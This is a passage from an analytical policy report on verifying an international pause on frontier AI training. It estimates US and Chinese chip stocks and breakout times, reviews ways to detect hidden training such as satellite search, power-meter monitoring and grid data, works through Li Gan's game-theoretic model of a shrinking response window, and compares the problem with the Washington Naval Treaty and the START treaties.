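Epoch's median estimate for smuggled chips was about 3% of the world total at the end of 2025, more than twice the 1.4% at the top of Plan A's range. The two estimates measure different things, because smugglers had several years rather than one and have already left a good deal of evidence, as the list of indictments shows. Still, the comparison suggests that 1.4% is not a safe upper limit. China could exceed it by leaving most of its smuggled chips undeclared and also diverting some from its own factories. American officials would probably know that chips were missing but be unable to prove where they were.

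### What the counts imply for breakout times

These stock figures go out of date within months. The world's AI compute tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*, so about 13 million of the 20 million H100e were new that year. The compute companies sell each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, they would add another 33 million H100e in 2026, for a total of about 50 million.

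If the shares by location have held, the United States has about 36 million H100e and China 5 million. Adding Chinese production and likely smuggling to the end-2025 stock gives China closer to 3.5 million. With a middle figure of 4 million for China, the ratio of US to Chinese compute is nine to one, close to the ten-to-one ratio between State A and State B in the earlier examples.

Both fleets are now large enough to finish a run of 10²⁷ FLOP quickly. If a quarter of each side's chips could work together, the United States would finish in about three days and China in about a month. The table therefore tests both fleets against a larger run of 10²⁸ FLOP. It leaves out conversion delays and new chips, and assumes the same 40% utilization as before.

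| Assumption | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of 36 million and of 4 million H100e | 32 days | 9.5 months |
| China has 6 million H100e | 32 days | 6.3 months |
| Only half of China's chips are any good for training | 32 days | 19 months |
| China can use its whole fleet, the United States a quarter | 32 days | 2.4 months |
| Each side uses one large site | 8 months | 10 years |

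Errors in the chip counts change China's time by a few months but do not reverse the order. Chip quality matters more. Roughly half the compute in China at the end of 2025 came from Chinese-designed chips, which may be much less useful than their ratings suggest. The Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, could not complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Better software could eventually fix this.

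The last row compares Horinger with SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center, which has about 14 times as much computing power. China may have sites larger than Horinger that outsiders have not measured. If a large training run has to take place at one site, national totals are a poor guide to what each side could train, and links between data centers become as important as chips.

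Extra production would make little difference to a run of this size. If China started with a million usable chips, adding all of Huawei's current output would let it finish in about 7.5 months instead of 9.5. Switching all of SMIC's advanced capacity to Ascend chips on the first day would save only about another week, because of the six-month delay. Losing Taiwan would delay the United States by about three days. Over several years under a training cap, however, each side's stock would gradually come to depend on its production, and the gap could widen toward Nvidia's present advantage or narrow toward Rhodium's five-to-one ratio.

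A secret breakout is much harder to estimate. Plan A's range of 0.1% to 1.4% of the world total would be 50,000 to 700,000 H100e today. A training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take about 19 months on 50,000 H100e and about six weeks on 700,000.

The American advantage also depends on the US government being able to take over chips from their owners. Most of the chips serve cloud customers, advertising and other business, and no single laboratory controls more than a small share. At the end of 2025 OpenAI had 1.7 million H100e and used roughly half of that to serve its customers. All of China had about the same total, so OpenAI alone would have started a race about level with a Chinese government that had pooled every chip in the country.

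## How long a rival would have to detect and answer a breakout

A state can answer a breakout in time only if:

detection delay + response delay < time the breakout needs to become decisive

Detection delay is the time from the start of the breakout until the other side has evidence it trusts. Response delay is the time it then takes to choose an answer and carry it out. Suppose a covert project trains a model with 10²⁷ FLOP on 100,000 hidden H100-equivalents, which takes about nine and a half months, and suppose finishing the run is decisive. If the other state finds out after six months and needs 30 days to convert its own chips, it has two and a half months left to train its own model. State A from the earlier examples, with two million chips, could finish the same run in two weeks. State B, with 200,000, would need almost five months, so it would have to stop the project instead.

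Researchers know most about the first of these delays, but they have mostly studied whether inspectors could find a hidden site, and much less often how long the search would take.

### Finding undeclared chips

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, expect finding undeclared sites to be the first part of verification to fail as dangerous training comes to need fewer chips. They are more confident that inspectors could track new chips from the factories and monitor known sites, or switch those sites off if monitoring failed.

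Koopmanschap and Barten start from Epoch AI's count of chip owners. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million are attributed to China and 3.36 million belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these too. That would leave about a million chips unaccounted for, a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

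Inspectors can't find chips from the owner's name alone. Epoch AI had located buildings housing only about 15% of the total, but it looked only for large sites it could confirm from public sources. The count is also nearly a year out of date.

How easily inspectors could find the building itself depends on its size. The last column below uses the same chip speed as the earlier examples.

| H100-equivalents at the site | Power | Chance of finding it | Time to train 10²⁷ FLOP there |
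|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Good, and hard to prevent | 9.5 months |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Good, unless someone is hiding it | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Much lower | 80 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Very low from outside | 800 years |

The drop below 10,000 rests on a single public analysis. A program for recognizing data centers in satellite images found every one above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. Four sites is a very small sample, and intelligence agencies may do much better than public researchers, but nobody was trying to hide the sites in the sample. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could fully rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI as warning that it can miss American sites below 100 megawatts and that these could add up to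 a lot of compute.

A single site small enough to avoid detection by satellite would take years to finish a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP. But it could finish 10²⁶ FLOP in under ten months, and several sites may be able to share a run. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, give this as one reason to track chips through the supply chain instead of relying on a search for secret data centers. They also think that inspectors could start visiting sites and counting chips immediately, while most of the more technical methods need years of research.

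Human sources may be the best way to find a site that satellites miss. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance. Three are technical: security features built into chips, devices that read the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The others are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and spying. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical methods until researchers have improved them substantially. The human methods could start sooner, but how well they work depends on how many people know about the project and how loyal those people are.

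A researcher at MIRI guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring, a range that overlaps heavily with Plan A's. The researcher also suggests tracking people, and guesses that algorithmic progress would fall to about a third of its current speed if the 500 most important researchers stopped working on frontier AI. If that is right, inspectors could learn a lot by checking where a few hundred people work. This estimate would no longer hold once AI systems did most of the research.

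None of this work gives a good estimate of the detection delay. About the closest is CSIS's prediction that Washington would learn of major Chinese advances one or two years late, by which time the nine-month run above would be finished. The international authority could partly make up for slow detection by estimating how far a secret project might have got. The MIRI researcher discusses letting the authority run a closely supervised "shadow" project with as many chips as a covert one might have, but isn't sure this is wise, because it would mean doing the research the treaty is meant to prevent.

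### Power meters at known sites and on the grid

A state could also break out at a declared data center by training while claiming to serve customers. Inspectors might notice this within a day. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) proposes clamping a meter to the site's power supply, where the operator can't tamper with it. In each training step, the chips use a lot of power to compute, then less to exchange results. This cycle repeats about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Inference has no such rhythm because the mix of requests keeps changing.

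The rhythm of a real training run drifts as chips heat up or slow down, so Kimpson and colleagues used a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that tracks drifting signals. In simulations, it caught at least 96% of undisguised runs from five minutes of data, with a 1% false-alarm rate. They also tested eight ways an operator might disguise a run. Even against the most effective one, the method caught at least 87% of runs from a day of data, with a 0.1% false-alarm rate.

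In small training experiments, the most effective disguise also increased the compute a model needed to reach the same quality by 93% to 267%. At that rate, a run that would take State A 14 days would take 27 to 51 days. So either the meter would reveal the run, or the rival would have several more weeks.

All the power data came from a computer model, and nobody has yet tried the method on a large working data center. The meter responds to a regular cycle in power use, so other machinery with a similar rhythm can also set it off. Even at the lower false-alarm rate, inspectors who checked 1,000 sites every day would get about one false alarm a day, and they would need a way to resolve it before a government restarted its own training in response.

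In *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, Parshall (2026) examines how to find undeclared chips through the electricity grid. Even 16 H100s with cooling draw about 26 kilowatts day and night, about as much as 20 American households. Parshall thinks utility data could rule out homes altogether as hiding places and nearly always expose a site with its own meter. There is some precedent in British Columbia, where by the early 2010s cannabis growers were stealing power at thousands of sites, each using roughly as much as 16 H100s. The utility compared the power it sent out with the power its customers' meters recorded, and eventually cut the theft by over 80%.

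Some small sites would not stand out in the data, so inspectors would also have to visit buildings at random. Parshall estimated how many visits a year would give them a 95% chance of finding at least one site in a secret network within two years:

| Size of the secret run | Random inspections a year |
|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 40,000 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 6,700 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 800 |

Larger runs are easier to catch because they need more sites, and inspectors have to find only one. America's workplace safety agency does about 30,000 inspections a year, so the inspection rates in all but the first row look feasible. The estimates assume that an inspector never misses a site. They also give inspectors two years, which is as long as Parshall allows for the secret run, so inspectors might not find it until the day it finished. To leave a rival a year to respond, they would have to work twice as fast.

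These figures apply to the American grid and assume that inspectors can trust the data. That assumption is reasonable when a government is looking for a company or criminal group that is breaking its laws. A government that was itself breaking out could control the records. Parshall's method would therefore help a state show that it was policing its own territory, but would do much less to reveal a breakout ordered by the Chinese or American government.

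### Gan's model of a shrinking window

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models how the time available to respond changes during a pause. In the model, two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind, agree to stop improving their AI for 36 months. Both keep adding chips, and compute doubles every six months.

Capability in the model runs from 0, where AI automates machine learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed the leader would cover this distance in 18 months. The follower has two sources of progress:

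follower's speed = its own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

The second source is diffusion, the spread of the leader's methods to the follower. Each month it closes a share δ of the gap between them, 10.6% in Gan's main example, and at first it provides 81% of the follower's progress. It weakens as the follower gets closer and has less left to copy. For this reason the follower needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, even though it started only six months behind. If its own research ran at a constant speed a, and the gap was G, then:

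catch-up time = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

But the follower's research gets faster as its chips accumulate. Gan assumes that four times the compute makes research twice as fast, so research capacity doubles every year. While both countries comply, neither improves its models or adopts the other's methods, and the gap stays the same. A follower that breaks out after two years therefore faces the same gap as on the first day, with four times the research capacity:

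| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time in months |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 |
| 6 | 10.25 |
| 12 | 8.61 |
| 18 | 7.10 |
| 24 | 5.74 |

A government that tracked only the capability of each side's models would see no change in those two years, even though its time to respond fell by more than half. Powell's commitment problem also involves a shift in power, but here the shift is in latent compute.

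Inspections that are fast enough at the start of a pause can therefore become too slow later. If inspectors take ten months to detect a breakout that begins early in the pause, the leader still has two months to respond. If the breakout begins a year into the pause, the follower would already have overtaken the leader by the time inspectors detect it.

### The payoffs and the threat to restart

Whether the two countries would keep such an agreement depends on what each gains from it. Gan gives survival a value of 1 and control over what follows a value of 4, which the countries split equally unless one breaks out and the other doesn't respond. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is 90% if neither advances, 80% if one does, and 60% if both do. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. Each country then has four possible payoffs:

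| What happens | Payoff | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| It breaks out and its rival never answers | T = 3.2 | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 |
| Both comply | C = 2.5 | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 |
| Both race | R = 1.0 | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 |
| It waits while its rival advances | S = 0.6 | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so without monitoring both race and get 1.0 instead of 2.5.

Monitoring helps only if a country that catches its rival would really restart, which requires R to be larger than S. In terms of what restarting wins back and what it costs, the condition is:

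chance of surviving a race × share of control × value of control > extra development cost + extra risk of catastrophe × value of survival

The left side is 0.6 × 0.5 × 4 = 1.2, and the right side is 0.6 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.8, so the threat is credible here.

The leader's threat to race would not be credible if a race were dangerous enough. Gan also runs the model with risks from the scenario it is based on, where racing from the start of the pause has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. The leader would then rather let the follower advance than race, and because the follower knows this, no amount of monitoring deters it. After about six months of safety research during the pause, a race becomes survivable enough for the threat to work, and the agreement is possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

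In Aarne and Petrie's model, by contrast, a higher risk of catastrophe makes cheating less attractive. They assume that the other state always races once it discovers a breakout, whereas Gan considers whether it would want to. Gan's approach seems more realistic for a government that signed a pause because it feared a race. Such a government might do better to threaten sabotage, which would stop the rival's project without the government having to start its own.

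### How much monitoring deters, and how much each side would pay

Monitoring in the model has an intensity m, the average number of times a month that inspectors would detect a breakout in progress. If the cheating country needs w months to succeed, the chance of catching it in time is 1 − e^(−mw). A country that escapes detection gets 3.2, and one that inspectors catch ends up in a race worth 1.0. Compliance is at least as good as cheating when:

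e^(−mw) × T + (1 − e^(−mw)) × R ≤ C

Rearranging this gives:

m × w ≥ ln((T − R) / (C − R)) = ln(2.2 / 1.5) ≈ 0.383

With 12 months to catch the follower, inspectors need an intensity of about 0.032. With half the time they need twice the intensity.

Each country pays 27 × m for monitoring and will sign only if it still does better than in a race. It will therefore pay at most C − R, which is 1.5, so m can be at most 1.5 / 27, or about 0.056. The two conditions can both hold only if w is at least 0.383 / (1.5 / 27), or about 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time drops below that in month 18.9, and from then on at least one country would rather race than pay for enough monitoring.

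| Months into the pause | Intensity needed | Payoff after paying for monitoring | Better than a race (1.0)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0319 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 0.0374 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 0.0445 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 0.0539 | 1.04 | Just |
| 24 | 0.0667 | 0.70 | No |

The monitoring that deters cheating in this example is surprisingly weak. At the start of the pause, it would have only a 32% chance of catching a breakout in time, and would take 31 months on average to find one. Even the highest level of monitoring that both countries would pay for would catch slightly under half of breakouts in time. This is enough to deter a government that weighs its options as the model assumes, but one that misjudged its chances, or valued control more than Gan supposes, might still attempt a breakout and would probably succeed.

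Reducing a breakout's chance of success to 10% would take a monitoring intensity of about 0.19. At Gan's prices, that would cost 5.2, twice what cooperation is worth. A treaty meant to prevent extinction would presumably aim for a chance about this low, so its members would need much cheaper monitoring or a much stronger wish to avoid a race.

Parshall's inspections suggest that monitoring could be considerably cheaper, at least in a country with honest records. A 95% chance of detection within two years corresponds to a monitoring intensity of about 0.125. That is four times the intensity needed to deter Gan's follower at first, and it would still be enough if the follower's catch-up time fell to just over three months. At Gan's prices, either country would pay for less than half that intensity, but 800 inspections a year would hardly strain a large state's budget.

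### How the date moves

Month 18.9 depends heavily on Gan's inputs:

| Change from the main example | Last month in which the agreement is possible |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never possible |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader would get 60% of the control in a race | 2.9 |
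| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |

With cheaper monitoring, the agreement lasts until month 31.8, when a breakout could no longer succeed before the pause was due to end. The main example assumes the leader can restart instantly. The 30-day conversion delay in the earlier breakout examples would by itself make that date four months earlier, and a government that spent another month arguing over the evidence would lose another four months.

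Equal safety research helps because it makes cooperation safer without making a breakout more attractive. The leader's share of control matters because a follower that expects to do badly in a race gains less from a deal that preserves its weak position, and so has less to lose by cheating.

The agreement lasts longer when compute grows more slowly. Gan assumes that compute grows fourfold a year, while the amount companies sell is currently growing about 2.5-fold. Plan A would slow growth during its pause to between 25% and 100% a year. If compute only doubled each year from the same starting point, then by Gan's equations the follower would still have a catch-up time of more than seven months at the end of the 36-month pause, and the agreement could last for as long as the model applies. In this respect Plan A's pause is safer than Gan's main example, though Plan A would have the two countries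 build up an enormous stock of compute beforehand.

### More equal rivals

An agreement is harder to keep between more equal rivals. A follower with more compute relies less on diffusion, and its own research doesn't slow down as it catches up. Gan varies this while keeping the follower six months behind:

| Follower's own research capacity, compared with the leader's | Catch-up time at the start (months) | Last month in which the agreement is possible |
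|---|---|---|
| 13% (main example) | 12.0 | 18.9 |
| 27% | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| 42% | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| 100% | 4.4 | Never possible |

China probably belongs in the middle of this table. The follower in the main example does as much research as 1.7% of the leader's compute would allow, while China has roughly a ninth of American compute. By Gan's rule, a ninth of the compute gives a third of the research capacity, so the agreement would last between 2.5 and 8 months. This comparison is crude. Chinese chips are worse for training than their ratings suggest, which would help the agreement last longer. But American compute is split among several companies, so a Chinese government that pooled its chips could have more than a ninth of the leading American project's compute.

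If the two countries are also equal in capability, a secret advance puts the cheating country ahead at once. Gan then has to assume how long a lead must be to be decisive. If a six-month lead is enough, no agreement is possible. If a 12-month lead is needed, the agreement can last until month 12.4, and if an 18-month lead is needed, it can last until month 22.8.

These results seem to contradict the argument that evenly matched states deter each other best, but the difference comes mostly from the speed of detection. When each side notices a breakout within two weeks, as in the earlier example, equal chip stocks leave the cheater only two weeks ahead. Gan's inspectors may take years, and by then an equal rival would long since have won. In the model, near equals can still reach an agreement if monitoring is cheap. At half the cost, the shortest workable window falls to 3.45 months, less than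 the 4.4 months that a follower with equal compute needs.

### Whether a temporary lead is decisive

Gan says that the payoffs are chosen, not estimated, and that no evidence guides the values of survival and control. The dates therefore show how the conditions fit together, and month 18.9 is not a forecast of how long a treaty would last. The decline in catch-up time is more reliable because it follows from letting compute grow while capability stays fixed, and Gan finds it in every variation that gives a country some time to respond.

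A more serious problem is that the model counts a breakout as decisive once the follower overtakes the leader's frozen models, even if the leader would still reach the top of the scale first. Suppose the follower breaks out on the first day and the leader does nothing for the full 36 months of the pause. Once ahead, the follower has nobody left to copy and continues at 13% of the speed the leader could manage. When the pause ends, the leader restarts and still reaches the top of the scale first, in month 39.6.

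In the main example, a breakout helps the follower only if it can use a temporary lead before the leader passes it again, for example by stealing the leader's models, disabling its data centers or winning concessions. If what matters is instead being first to build AI that surpasses all human experts, the follower has no reason to cheat. Which of these cases applies also determines how much a lead of weeks or months matters under an equal quota, but it can't be determined from the model.

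The threat from the leader may be greater. Gan simply assumes that the follower (in practice, China) has 12 months to respond to a secret program by the leader (the United States). If that time also shrinks as the leader's compute grows, and 12 months of full-speed progress are decisive, the agreement ends in month 12.4. Because its research is so much faster, the leader would not later lose its advantage as the follower does. China therefore has at least as much reason as the United States to worry about growing chip stockpiles.

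The model also assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm. If they sometimes did, a country might restart in response to a breakout that wasn't happening, and each side would be less willing to pay for monitoring. The model's monitoring cost also leaves out the harm from inspectors learning a country's secrets, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle to arms control. An article in War on the Rocks argues that these problems make each other worse in AI, because more monitoring exposes more secrets, while limits on what inspectors can see leave doubts that domestic opponents of the treaty can use to demand more monitoring. If countries value their secrets highly, the true cost of monitoring could be well above Gan's figure, and doubling that figure is enough to rule out the agreement from the start.

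Gan looks at one decision at a time, but repeated dealings could make cooperation easier, because two governments that expect to renew a pause for many years have more to lose by breaking it. However, racing remains a stable outcome in the model even when an agreement is possible, because each government will cheat if it expects the other to.

A rival could also respond with an attack rather than a restart. The MIRI researcher expects leaders who believe superintelligence would kill everyone to threaten to destroy any project they can't inspect, which the researcher calls "verification at gunpoint". An attack could take days instead of months, so the rival could act later and still be in time. But it would need to know where the project was, and inspectors are least likely to find the smaller sites.

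### What a freeze on chip production would change

Gan does not model a freeze on chip production, but the equations suggest that a freeze would stop catch-up time from falling, because it falls only as compute grows. If both countries stopped adding chips on the first day, the follower's research capacity would stay the same. With Gan's starting values, the follower would need about 15 months to catch up whether it broke out in the first month or the thirtieth, so the agreement would no longer have an end date.

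The freeze would have to come early, and chips already in production would keep arriving for about half a year unless the treaty covered them. If compute kept growing at Gan's rate for a year before the freeze took effect, the follower's catch-up time would settle at about ten months. That is still more than the 6.89 months the agreement requires, but it leaves less time to respond than an earlier freeze would.

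A freeze would also make detection easier. As Koopmanschap and Barten point out, if no new chips can reach hidden sites, inspectors only have to find the ones that existed when the treaty began. They could search for those chips for years while the chips wore out. Tracking every new chip to a monitored site would have the same effect on the search without closing the factories. But the monitored chips would keep accumulating, and a state that expelled the inspectors could use them all, so tracking alone would not stop the response window from shrinking.

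A freeze alone would not be enough between near equals. With a freeze, a follower that had as much compute as the leader but was six months behind would catch up in about five months instead of 4.4. That is too short for the agreement to work at Gan's monitoring cost, but at half that cost the agreement could begin and would not run out. A freeze limits only hardware, so any country that secretly developed better algorithms would also shorten the window.

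A freeze would also not lengthen the breakout times that exist when it begins. The United States would keep its roughly ninefold lead in compute for as long as the freeze lasted, so the terms that make the agreement last longest would also preserve the inequality China has most reason to resent.

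## How earlier arms treaties treated stored weapons and building capacity

Rivals have accepted arms limits knowing that one of them could rebuild much faster than the other. In 1922, Japan agreed to keep a smaller battle fleet than the United States under a treaty that did not restrict American shipyards. In 2002 and again in 2010, Russia signed treaties that let the United States keep thousands of nuclear warheads in storage. The naval limits lapsed at the end of 1936, five years before Japan and the United States went to war. The nuclear limits were mostly observed until they expired in 2026, even after inspections had stopped.

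### What the Washington Naval Treaty limited

In 1921 the United States, Britain and Japan were in a battleship race that at least two of them could not afford. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* describes British leaders' fear that the American program would outpace theirs, in a year when Britain's economy shrank by nearly a tenth. The three countries, along with France and Italy, agreed to limit their capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). The treaty text, in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), sets replacement tonnage at 525,000 each for the United States and Britain and 315,000 for Japan, a ratio of 5:5:3.

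The treaty also blocked several shortcuts back to a larger fleet:

- The three powers had to scrap most of the capital ships they were building. They had six months to make each one unfit for war and another year to finish the job, usually by sinking the ship or breaking it up.
- With a few exceptions, nobody could start a new capital ship for ten years.
- Nobody could prepare merchant ships in peacetime for conversion into warships, beyond strengthening their decks for guns of up to six inches.
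- A member at war could not seize warships that its yards were building for other countries.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 did not limit shipyards, or the mills and factories that made armor and guns. It did not provide for inspections, though each power had to tell the others when it began building a replacement ship. It set no limit on the number of cruisers, destroyers or submarines, and it let each power build two aircraft carriers from hulls it would otherwise have scrapped. Japan's two, the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*, later took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor.

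In return for its lower ratio, Japan got Article XIX, which barred new fortifications and naval bases on many Pacific islands, including Guam and the Philippines. It also barred the United States from enlarging its existing repair yards there. Hawaii was exempt, but it is thousands of miles from Japan. Without strong bases farther west, the American fleet would have struggled to fight near Japan in the first months of a war. The National Interest concludes that this gave Japan naval dominance in the western Pacific, despite its smaller fleet. The United States gave up little, because Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes did not expect Congress to pay for such bases.

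### Two Japanese views of American industry

Japanese officers disagreed bitterly about the Washington Naval Treaty, and both sides based their case on American industrial power. The leading figures were two unrelated admirals named Kato. The historian Sadao Asada reconstructed the dispute from Japanese naval records for Goldstein and Maurer's *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (1994).

Kato Tomosaburo, Japan's navy minister and chief delegate, thought Japan would lose an unlimited race with the United States. He had told a parliamentary committee in 1919 that if Japan tried to compete, it was a foregone conclusion that "we are simply not up to it". A treaty would at least keep American yards from building more battleships.

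Kato Kanji, the Japanese delegation's chief naval expert, argued that the United States could safely keep a small fleet in peacetime because its industry could build warships quickly once a war began. Japan's industry could not, he argued, so Japan needed a large fleet. Applied to chips, Kato's argument would allow the state with less capacity to make them a larger stockpile to compensate.

Kanji wanted Japan to have at least 70% of American naval strength. Japanese planners assumed that a fleet crossing the Pacific would need to be 50% stronger than the defender to win. On that assumption, the American fleet would lose at a ratio of 10 to 7, which made it 43% stronger, but could win at 10 to 6, which made it 67% stronger.

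Tomosaburo compared the treaty with the race Japan would otherwise face, while Kanji compared Japan's position with America's on the day a war began. Both comparisons were reasonable, but Tomosaburo overruled Kanji and signed. A Chinese government considering a training cap would face much the same choice, because the cap would restrain American training but not Nvidia's much larger chip output.

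American negotiators sometimes used their industrial advantage as a threat. Before a 1927 conference on limiting smaller warships, Rear Admiral Hilary Jones told the Japanese that if they refused the same ratio for these ships, the United States would achieve it by outbuilding them. A state slow to break out might expect similar pressure at every treaty review. But the threat did not work very well. The 1927 conference collapsed over a quarrel between Britain and the United States, and in 1930 Japan got nearly 70% of American tonnage in smaller warships overall.

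### Why Japan left

The United States made little use of its shipyards while the treaty lasted. According to a complaint in a later U.S. Senate document, the country scrapped about $300 million worth of ships and then let its navy fall below the strength the treaty allowed. By 1930, according to Kato Kanji, Japan had 74% of American strength in smaller warships and over 80% in heavy cruisers. A Japanese navy committee had concluded two years earlier that the treaty was on the whole advantageous because it constrained two much stronger industrial powers.

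Japan left the naval treaties anyway. Kato Tomosaburo died in 1923, and no later navy minister controlled the officers who opposed the limits. Their anger peaked over the London treaty of 1930. It held Japan to 60% of the American total in heavy cruisers, although the United States promised to delay three of its ships, which kept the actual ratio slightly above 70% until 1936. It also gave Japan 52,700 tons of submarines when the navy wanted 78,000. Naval opponents claimed that the government had violated the emperor's right of supreme command, according to the National Diet Library's *London Naval Conference*. Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi, who had accepted the treaty, was shot that November.

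Osumi Mineo, navy minister from 1933, forced out many of the officers who supported limits. Japan gave notice at the end of 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty two years later. Osumi told the Welsh journalist Gareth Jones (1935) that Japan still wanted a new treaty, but one that treated the three powers as equals.

National pride, ambitions in China and weak civilian government probably explain Japan's withdrawal from the treaty better than fear of American shipyards does. Fear of the yards would have been a strong reason to stay, because the treaty limited what they could build. But Kanji and his allies were planning for an early, decisive battle, in which the ships afloat on the first day would matter more than the ones an enemy could build later.

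### The American building program of 1940

The U.S. Congress passed the Naval Expansion Act on July 19, 1940, soon after the fall of France, authorizing another 1,325,000 tons of warships. The 385,000 tons of capital ships alone exceeded Japan's entire allowance under the old treaty. Congress also authorized up to $250 million to enlarge shipyards and plants for guns, munitions and armor.

Even the United States could not build these ships quickly. Time's *NAVY*, an inventory published that summer, gives the completion dates for large ships already under construction before the new act:

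| Year due | Battleships | Aircraft carriers | Cruisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1941 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1942 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 1943 | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| 1944 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| 1945 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The yards later beat this schedule, delivering the first of a new class of large carriers at the end of 1942 and several more in 1943. A breakout estimate based on peacetime output can therefore be too long, although rivals in this case still had years of warning.

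Japan used that warning to plan an attack. *Estimate of the Situation Prior to Outbreak of War*, a study former Japanese officers prepared after the war, records what the navy expected in late 1941. The navy put its strength at about 70% of the American navy's, or 75% counting only ships fit for action. It thought American shipyards had well over three times Japan's capacity and could outbuild Japan five or six times over if they switched to mass production and converted merchant ships. The United States had more than 1.9 million tons of warships planned or under construction, and Japan had less than 320,000. On an optimistic view, the Japanese navy's strength would fall to about 50% of the American navy's in 1943 and 30% or less in 1944.

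At a conference with the emperor on November 5, the army's chief of staff argued that each day of delay put Japan at a greater disadvantage. His first reason was that Japan could not keep pace with the United States in an arms race, especially in aircraft. Japan attacked a month later. It expected its relative strength to halve within about three years and chose to fight while it still had a chance, a situation that Robert Powell's commitment problem describes well.

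American shipbuilding and the loss of oil imports both influenced the timing. Japan imported about 90% of its oil, mostly from the United States, which had cut off supplies that summer. Japan's reserves would last two years at most, so it would probably have faced a deadline even if no new American ships were coming. The shift in naval strength also came after the treaty had lapsed, so it is better evidence that uncapped building capacity is dangerous once limits end than that unequal capacity makes limits fail.

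### Warheads that could go back on missiles

A modern long-range missile can carry several nuclear warheads, each aimed at a different target. Removing some of them ("downloading") is the cheapest way to comply with a lower limit, because the country keeps the missile, its launcher and the warheads. Putting them back ("uploading") is fairly simple. Crews might be able to load bombers in days or weeks, while submarines would take months because they have to return to port in turn.

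The 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) discouraged countries from leaving warhead places on their missiles empty. It counted a fixed number of warheads for each type of missile, however many a particular missile carried, as the Arms Control Association explains. The American Trident II counted as eight, so a submarine with 20 of them used up 160 warheads of the American limit, even if each missile carried only four. Leaving places empty did not free up any of the limit, and filling them would not have put the United States over it.

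START I let each side lower the number of warheads attributed to some missile types, but only by 1,250 warheads in total. For the largest reductions, a side generally had to destroy the platform that held the warheads and fit a new one, which made putting warheads back on the missiles slower.

The Moscow Treaty of 2002 dropped this approach. It called for each side to have no more than 1,700 to 2,200 deployed strategic warheads by the end of 2012. It did not limit missiles or stored warheads, and it had no inspections of its own. Russia had wanted the United States to destroy the warheads it removed, but signed even though Washington refused.

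New START, signed in 2010, restored inspections and limits on launchers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2018), each side could have up to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total. Inspectors counted the warheads actually on each missile, so the submarine in the example above would count as 80. Its crew could add another 80 stored warheads, which the treaty did not limit. Each bomber counted as one warhead even though some could carry many more.

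In 2011 the Federation of American Scientists' *New START Aggregate Numbers Released* estimated that the United States had about 1,950 strategic warheads available for use, including bombs and cruise missiles at bomber bases, and another 2,290 in reserve. Deploying the whole reserve would have more than doubled the ready force, if the missiles and bombers had room for all of it.

Each government protected the advantage it had. An analysis by the Federation of American Scientists (2010) found that in the New START negotiations, the United States resisted limits on uploading (returning stored warheads to deployed missiles and bombers), while Russia resisted lower limits on warheads. Russia was retiring old missiles and had fewer missiles and bombers than the treaty allowed, so it had less room to upload. After the limits took effect in 2018, Russia complained that it could not confirm that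 the United States had permanently converted some submarine launch tubes and bombers.

American officials defended the reserve partly by pointing to Russian factories. Russia could still produce new warheads in quantity, while the United States had stopped mass-producing plutonium cores for its warheads in 1989. The United States therefore relied more on its stock and Russia more on its production capacity, and each worried about the other's advantage. A chip treaty would have no such balance at present, since the United States leads in both stock and production capacity.

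*The “New START” Agreement*, a New Paradigms Forum commentary, pointed out that both sides could load many extra weapons onto bombers, and that New START might even permit more deployed warheads than the Moscow Treaty. It treated these gaps in the rules as a minor concern, arguing that treaties mostly record reductions governments are already willing to make, and put more weight on openness than on exact numbers.

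### What counted as a militarily significant violation

American officials judged a treaty verifiable if they could detect a "militarily significant" violation in time to respond and offset the threat, according to *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, another Congressional Research Service report. They did not expect to catch every violation. The response window for a training cap is nearly the same test.

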